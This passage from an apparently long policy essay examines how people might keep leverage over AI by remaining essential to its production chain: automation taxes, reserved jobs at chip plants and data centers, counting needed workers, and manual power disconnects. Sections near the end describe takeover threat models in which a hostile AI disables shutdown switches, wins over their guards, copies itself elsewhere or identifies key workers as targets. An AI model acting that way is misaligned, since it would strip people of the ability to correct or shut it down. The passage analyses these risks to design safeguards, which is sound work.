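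But a regulator can reduce the number of operators it requires. The commission has accepted a plan by NuScale, a reactor designer, for three operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room, though each reactor is much smaller than a conventional one.

Safety rules are unreliable protection for leverage because they depend on people being safer than machines. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) reports that the trucking industry already argues driverless trucks will save lives. If accident figures eventually support this claim, regulators who care only about safety will have good reason to stop requiring a driver, even if society loses some leverage over AI as a result.

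### Governments that pay for automation

Governments also encourage firms to automate, on a larger scale. In 2015, China named robotics as a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan. Local governments in manufacturing regions such as Guangdong then subsidized factories' robot purchases. In March 2025, officials announced a state-backed venture fund that they expected to attract around one trillion yuan (about $138 billion) for robotics, AI and other advanced technology. China's working-age population is shrinking, so its leaders have a reason to automate even without a rivalry with the United States.

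The American government mostly encourages automation through the tax code, especially the full write-off for equipment that Congress made permanent in 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended support for robotics and faster permits for data centers and chip plants. It also called for training more electricians and cooling technicians, so the plan would strengthen the human workforce behind AI while speeding up the replacement of those workers.

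American politicians sometimes side with workers against automation. In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, backed the dockworkers and wrote that the money saved by automating ports was nowhere near the harm to workers. But seven months later he signed a law that permanently lets businesses deduct the full price of equipment at once. A port operator can use this deduction when it buys an automated crane, although the dockworkers' contract may require it to keep a person at the controls.

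### Six remedies for the Layoff Trap

Deliberately slowing the loss of leverage would require changing what firms gain from automating. Falk and Tsoukalas, whose Layoff Trap model shows how competing firms lose customers by automating those customers' jobs, compare six ways to change that gain. The table applies their formulas to the earlier example of seven firms.

| Measure | Version used in the example | Share each firm automates | Best share for all seven firms |
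|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining | Displaced workers recover 60% of their wage instead of 30% | 67% | 50% |
| Universal basic income | Any amount | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | Any rate below 100% | 65% | 35% |
| Profit sharing | Workers receive all the profits | 61% | 35% |
| Agreement among firms | Five of the seven join | 45% (members), 65% (others) | 35% |
| Automation tax | 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

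A basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates, so it doesn't affect the decision to automate. A tax on profits doesn't either. A firm that can earn $100 by automating and $90 by not automating would keep $80 or $72 after a 20 percent tax, so it would still automate.

Profit sharing helps because workers spend part of what they receive on the firms' products. But in this example they spend only half of it, and the firm that shared the profit gets back only a seventh of that. Each dollar a firm shares returns about 7 cents in sales, so no firm would share its profits voluntarily.

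An agreement to limit automation works only if every firm joins and complies. Each member would earn more by quietly automating further, and its rivals can't easily see how it organizes its work. They also can't undo automation once a firm has paid for it. The automation tax avoids these problems because it makes each task more expensive to automate. A tax of 0.30 charges a firm for the six-sevenths of the lost sales that fall on its rivals.

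The results look worse for leverage. Retraining narrows the gap in the table by making automation less harmful to sales, but firms respond by automating slightly more. An agreement among all seven firms would lower the automation rate only to 35 percent, because lost leverage doesn't reduce their joint profit. A tax still works if it also includes h, the value to humanity of having a person do the task. With h at 0.2, as in the earlier example, a tax of 0.50 would reduce the rate to the 15 percent that is best for everyone.

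Falk and Tsoukalas judge the six measures only by whether they close this gap. A basic income might still be worth having because it keeps people out of poverty. Falk and Tsoukalas also find that the tax must be higher when AI produces more per task than a person.

### A price for something nobody sells

To tax lost leverage, a government would need a value for h, which has no market price. Falk and Tsoukalas can estimate lost sales from wages, spending and the earnings of displaced workers, but no such figures exist for leverage.

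But the tax doesn't need to be exact, because in the model the loss grows with the square of the gap between actual and ideal automation. Suppose the right tax for a chip plant is 0.2 per task. A tax of 0.1 closes half the gap, which removes three-quarters of the loss. A tax of 0.4 overshoots and leaves the loss as large as it would be with no tax, but any tax between zero and 0.4 reduces it. A government could therefore start with a low rate and be fairly confident of doing some good, provided the true value of leverage wasn't close to zero.

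People who trust AI, or who expect to be able to control it by other means, would put h near zero and see the tax as pure waste. Those who expect AI to be dangerous might think no tax could be high enough. A government would have to choose between these views without evidence that could settle which is right.

The value per worker also depends on how many workers AI needs. Suppose people would pay $100 billion a year to keep their leverage. If that leverage depends on ten million workers, it is worth $10,000 a year per worker, and a tax at that rate might delay some automation. If it depends on a thousand, it is worth $100 million a year per worker, and a tax at that rate would amount to a ban. So a tax that reflected this value would have to rise steeply as the number of workers AI needs fell.

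The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity can be safer than a tax when the harm rises sharply and the regulator is unsure what firms will do. The same reasoning applies to the last few people who can do an essential job. If a tax on automation is slightly too low, the firm automates the job and the leverage is gone. A rule that protects the job avoids this risk because nobody has to guess the right tax rate. A tax suits ordinary jobs better, because losing one more makes little difference.

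### Robot taxes so far

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that governments tax robots that take people's jobs. That same year, the European Parliament voted down a proposal to consider such a tax. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a robot tax on large American companies. All three proposals were meant to help workers who lost their jobs to machines.

In 2017 South Korea reduced a tax deduction for investment in automation equipment by up to two percentage points. This is the case people most often cite as a robot tax, but it reduced a subsidy and didn't tax robots. Six years later the country still had the world's highest density of industrial robots. Cutting a subsidy is probably the easiest place to start, since the government saves money and doesn't have to define a robot.

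Employers of American dockworkers have paid something closer to an automation tax since 1960. Shipping containers allowed people elsewhere to pack cargo that dockworkers used to load piece by piece. Arbitrators, whose decision is reproduced in USMX's contract, set a charge for such containers of 35 cents a ton on conventional ships, 70 cents on partly converted ships and $1 on ships with more extensive conversions, so the charge rose with the degree of automation. Employers still pay three royalties of $1 a ton, which go toward dockworkers' pay and health care.

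The royalties compensated workers, but containers still replaced the old way of loading ships. Two of the three dollar rates date from 1960 and 1971, and inflation has removed most of their value. Foreign competition also limited the charges. In 2015 the union and employers cut the combined assessment on Caribbean cargo at several southern ports from $5.10 to 55 cents a ton, because it was hurting carriers that used union labor.

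A national automation tax would face the same problem on a larger scale. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that firms might automate abroad, and suggest that countries coordinate or put a charge on imports, as some do for carbon. Officials could estimate how much a firm has automated from its payroll and purchasing records. That would be hard when a new design removes the task without a robot taking it over, as with Nvidia's cable-free server trays.

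Some economists also think a robot tax should be temporary. Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in which the best tax rate falls to zero as displaced workers retire and younger people choose other careers. That makes sense if the tax is meant to protect workers' incomes, but leverage shrinks when young people avoid a trade, because eventually nobody would know how to, for example, grow a silicon crystal without AI.

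### Jobs reserved for people

Governments could instead reserve a few critical jobs for people, as nuclear regulators already do for safety. The wages would be small compared with the cost of a data center. Meta's Hyperion data center is to cost $50 billion and have 1,000 permanent workers. Even if robots could do all their work for free, keeping the workers on at $150,000 each would cost $150 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the construction budget.

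The larger drawback is losing whatever AI could have produced if people hadn't held it back. Suppose the rest of the AI production chain could double every year, but the number of qualified crystal growers increased by only 10 percent a year. After five years the chain could have been 32 times as large, but the shortage of growers would hold it to about 1.6 times. If the missing computing power would have helped researchers cure diseases, people would die because of the rule.

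A government could reduce this cost by reserving jobs that people can learn quickly, but workers in those jobs are the easiest to replace and so have the least leverage. The government might do better to reserve a rare skill and pay to train many more people in it before the shortage begins. Revenue from an automation tax could fund their apprenticeships.

Reserved jobs can also continue after the work is no longer needed. For years, American railroads had to pay firemen to ride on diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend. An AI production chain full of such jobs would employ many people who had no leverage. The dockworkers' contract comes close to this problem. According to an appendix, operators with cameras and sensors can place containers as precisely as automated cranes. If the cranes can work without them, the operators' power comes from the contract rather than from the need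 for their work.

A rule that preserves leverage would therefore have to restrict machines as well as require human workers. It could, for example, ban robots that can repair chip-printing machines from chip plants. But a plant designed to stop without people would also stop if a pandemic kept workers home. If it were a power station, hospitals would lose electricity along with the data centers. This is a good reason to reserve jobs for people only where nearly all the output goes to AI.

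Reserving jobs for people depends less on every country joining than a tax does. By the logic of Kremer's O-ring model, people keep their leverage as long as one essential task still needs them. The Netherlands could in principle preserve that leverage for everyone by reserving work for people at ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. But the Dutch would then hold the leverage, and other countries would have another reason to develop their own machines, which China is already trying to do because of export controls.

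### Counting the workers

Counting the people AI still needs, as Cotra proposes, would cost much less than imposing a tax or reserving jobs for humans. A government would need that count to raise the tax as the minimum human workforce falls, or to choose which jobs to reserve.

Companies already report similar information. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed to it. But this question misses robots that fill vacancies, and employers may not want to blame automation. An inspector would learn more by watching what happens when a chip plant's technicians take a week off.

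The strongest objection to the count is that it would also be a list of targets. Anyone who knew that a chip plant depended on nine technicians would know whom to bribe, threaten or kill. That includes foreign governments, criminals and, if Cotra's fears are justified, AI systems. A government could keep the details secret and publish only totals, but AI systems that help run the plants might work out the list themselves.

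Counting also requires deciding where the AI production chain ends. A line worker who repairs the cables to a data center may also maintain a town's power supply. She belongs in the count because the data center would fail without her. But that doesn't mean the government should tax the robot that might replace her, since everyone in the town would pay the tax through their electricity bills.

Counting the workers AI depends on would not by itself slow the loss of leverage, because mine owners who learned that the total was only 50,000 would still profit from automating their mines. But a count could help people agree on when to act. It would also be useful to people who think AI will be safe, because it would show which parts of the supply chain were short of workers.

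### Threats and early promises

Mohseni recommends monitoring AI's dependence on human labor as well as its abilities. He doesn't rely on dependence alone, so he also advises people to keep the ability to penalize AI and to bind it to acceptable terms while they still have leverage.

If the law required every new data center to have a manual power disconnect that no software could override, people could shut down the same fraction of AI's computing power however many data centers were built. An army, by contrast, would have to grow as fast as AI to remain the same threat. Someone would have to be at each disconnect to use it, though, and the disconnects would become less useful if AI systems learned to generate their own power or copied themselves to places without one.

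Such a switch would also give power to whoever controlled it. A government could use it against a company it disliked, and a hostile AI would have a reason to disable the switch or win over its guards. Mohseni also counts gentler measures as sanctions, such as a developer retiring a model or customers leaving it. These are easier to use often, but they work only while developers are still able to retire the model and customers are still able to leave.

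Law is one way to bind AI early. Mohseni cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that people could live on the income from their property if everyone, including AI systems, accepted the same laws. He also cites the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who want AI systems to have rights to own property and make contracts, so that they gain from trading with people.

These proposals are weakest for the most capable AI systems. Salib and Goldstein set those systems aside, writing that they "may simply not need anything from humans". A contract would protect people from such a system only if someone could enforce it or the system had its own reason to honor it. Terms agreed early could still help if they shaped how companies built AI, for example by requiring companies to show that a system accepts correction before letting it run a power station.

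Mohseni's comparison with mitochondria suggests what the terms might cover. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from independent bacteria. Most of their genes have since moved into the cell's nucleus, so the cell now controls the mitochondria, and the partnership has lasted. He takes this as evidence that lasting partnerships between very unequal partners are rarely balanced. For people, the equivalent might be to keep control over how AI systems copy themselves, including making the chips that new copies need. That would require reserving part of chipmaking for people, with the drawbacks already described.

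### Chip plants alone, or the whole economy

A rule limited to chip plants and data centers would cost far less than a general one. Suppose a government taxed firms $10,000 a year for each job they automated. If the tax covered all of the roughly 160 million jobs in the American economy and firms automated a tenth of them, they would pay $160 billion a year, nearly all of it for jobs that have nothing to do with AI's survival, such as waiting tables. If it covered only 500,000 jobs in chip plants and data centers, automating a tenth of them would cost firms $500 million a year.

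The narrow rule would also be easier to enforce, because there are few advanced chip plants and a large data center is hard to hide. But it would not cover the quartz mines, power stations and equipment makers. Companies might also move work outside the rule's scope, for instance by having a supplier assemble and test servers in an automated factory before delivering them.

Cotra expects regulation and habit to delay automation in the AI industry by a couple of years at most, partly because the industry has few consumer-protection rules and its managers like new technology. She adds that if the necessary abilities take several more years to arrive, firms will already have automated much of the chain with earlier systems and will be able to install the new ones quickly. She describes the question as an open research problem.

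The cases of the dockworkers and truck drivers partly support Cotra's estimate. A strong union or a worried public slowed automation in those jobs, and most data centers have neither. Nuclear power is an exception within the AI production chain, and it shows that a law written for a particular plant can keep people working there for decades. Cotra expects AI companies to take over suppliers that automate too slowly, but a company that bought a nuclear power station would still need licensed operators. Her estimate is therefore more convincing for the obstacles that exist now than for a law designed to preserve leverage. Such a law would have to pass against the wishes of some of the world's richest companies.

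Even a two-year delay could be valuable if people used it well. OpenAI and Anthropic used much shorter pauses in 2026 to work on safety. A government could use a longer one to complete the count, train workers and test whether AI systems accept correction. If the delay only postponed the same decisions, people would give up two years of output for little benefit.

A narrow rule seems the better starting point, since its costs fall where leverage is most likely to be at stake. But general-purpose robots would weaken it. A robot that learned to repair machines in a car factory could be trucked to a chip plant, and a rule covering only chip plants wouldn't stop anyone from building a million such robots. The rule could protect the technicians' jobs by keeping robots out of the plant during normal operation. But if the technicians refused to work, the owner might need only a few days and an emergency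 exemption to replace them with robots.
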